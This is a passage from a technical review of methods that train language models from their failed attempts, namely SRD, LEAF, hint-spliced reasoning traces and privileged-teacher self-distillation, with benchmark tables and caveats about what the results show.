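The programming test used a different answer format from the training problems, and the household tests took place in unseen environments, so this is better evidence than SDPO's original result. The gains were uneven, though. None of the eight SRD variants tested on the 4B model improved performance on all six types of ALFWorld task.

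SRD can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails, where GRPO gets no signal. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems, 98% of groups had no successful attempt. GRPO ended at a 0.0% success rate and GRPO with SRD at 60.6%. Both figures were measured during training, so they don't show how the model would do on new problems. The teacher had also seen the correct answer or a reference solution, whereas GRPO received only a mark. A better test would give both methods the same information.

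### Exploring with the last failure in view

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAF, a method that uses failures twice. While collecting data, the model sees its previous attempt at the problem, the verdict and any feedback, then tries again. Every fifth attempt starts afresh so that the model doesn't get stuck on one approach. Seeing the previous attempt matters because independent samples often fail in the same way. On MATH, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer. Across three test sets, the model repeated its previous answer 62.8% of the time when the prompt included that answer without feedback, and 35.9% of the time when feedback was added.

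Training then uses only the prompts that led to a correct retry. The model writes a new solution from the problem alone, and a copy that sees the stored failure and feedback scores each token. The loss is the same KL divergence as in SDPO, with a cap in mathematics on how much any one token can contribute. These are average accuracies, in per cent, over held-out mathematics, programming and science problems:

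| Training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct retries, rewritten | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| SDPO | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| SCoRe | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| GRPO | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| LEAF | 64.7 | 63.0 |

LEAF outperformed correct-only fine-tuning by 6.5 and 4.8 points, even though both methods drew on the same exploration. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten solutions were too different from what the model would write if it had not seen the failure.

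LEAF's lead over GRPO is smaller, and on Qwen it comes entirely from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.9%. GRPO was slightly ahead on programming. LEAF's answers were also 60% longer than the untrained model's, and across the methods tested, longer answers went with larger gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more reasoning rather than from anything specific to the stored failures.

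### Replacing the failure with a hint

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to help a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model correct its failed solutions. When a long solution fails, Gemini compares it with a reference solution, removes the error by cutting everything after the last useful paragraph, and inserts a hint in the Qwen model's style. If the Qwen model remains stuck, Gemini gives more explicit hints, from naming the next goal to carrying out one step. A 4-billion-parameter student model then learns from the finished solutions by ordinary fine-tuning.

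This produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, of which the Qwen model had solved only 768 without help. After filtering, the student was compared with students trained on unedited solutions and on correct ones alone:

| Training data | Solutions | AIME 2024–2026 | Proofs, average mark out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 |
| Correct without help | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 |
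| Repaired with hints | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 |

By design, the repaired set is larger than the correct-only set and covers harder problems, so the table can't show whether the hints themselves were useful or only the additional solutions they made possible. On proofs, the lead over correct-only training is too small to rule out chance. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare their method with GRPO.

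The student learned to write hints to itself. Working without a tutor, it did so in 30.5% of its proof attempts and explored more alternatives just afterwards. Attempts with these hints scored higher on average, but most of that advantage disappeared when attempts at the same problem were compared.

### When repair beats a penalty

Penalties help most when the model is already likely to produce the right step. When the right step is unlikely, repair should work better, because training on a correction can directly make that step more likely. But the correction has to come from somewhere, and intervention training required a reference solution to produce it.

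The feedback may need to contain more than the verdict "wrong". Chen's team replaced the feedback given to LEAF's teacher with feedback from a different attempt or problem. On the training problems, the teacher's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 79.3% for Qwen and from 78.4% to 76.6% for Olmo. The largest drop, nearly 14 points, was for Qwen in programming, where the feedback listed the failed tests. In mathematics and science, the feedback was only a verdict.

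Even good feedback helps only if the teacher can find the error. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier work in which finding a mistake required explicit reasoning. SDPO's teacher only scores existing text, so it cannot reason this way.

The model must also be able to make the correction without the teacher's extra information. A step such as "the answer must be 4, so subtract" is useless to a model that hasn't been given the answer. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) therefore used a language model to remove corrections that depended on this information before training on the rest. A teacher that has been given the answer also has little need to search or backtrack. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that such a teacher's token-by-token feedback can damage the searching and backtracking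 that long-reasoning models rely on, which can make them worse at repairing mistakes.

These problems make it risky to replace the reward entirely with a teacher. SRD keeps GRPO and gives the teacher a small weight. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) instead sends correct samples to GRPO and wrong ones to a teacher with feedback, whenever feedback exists.
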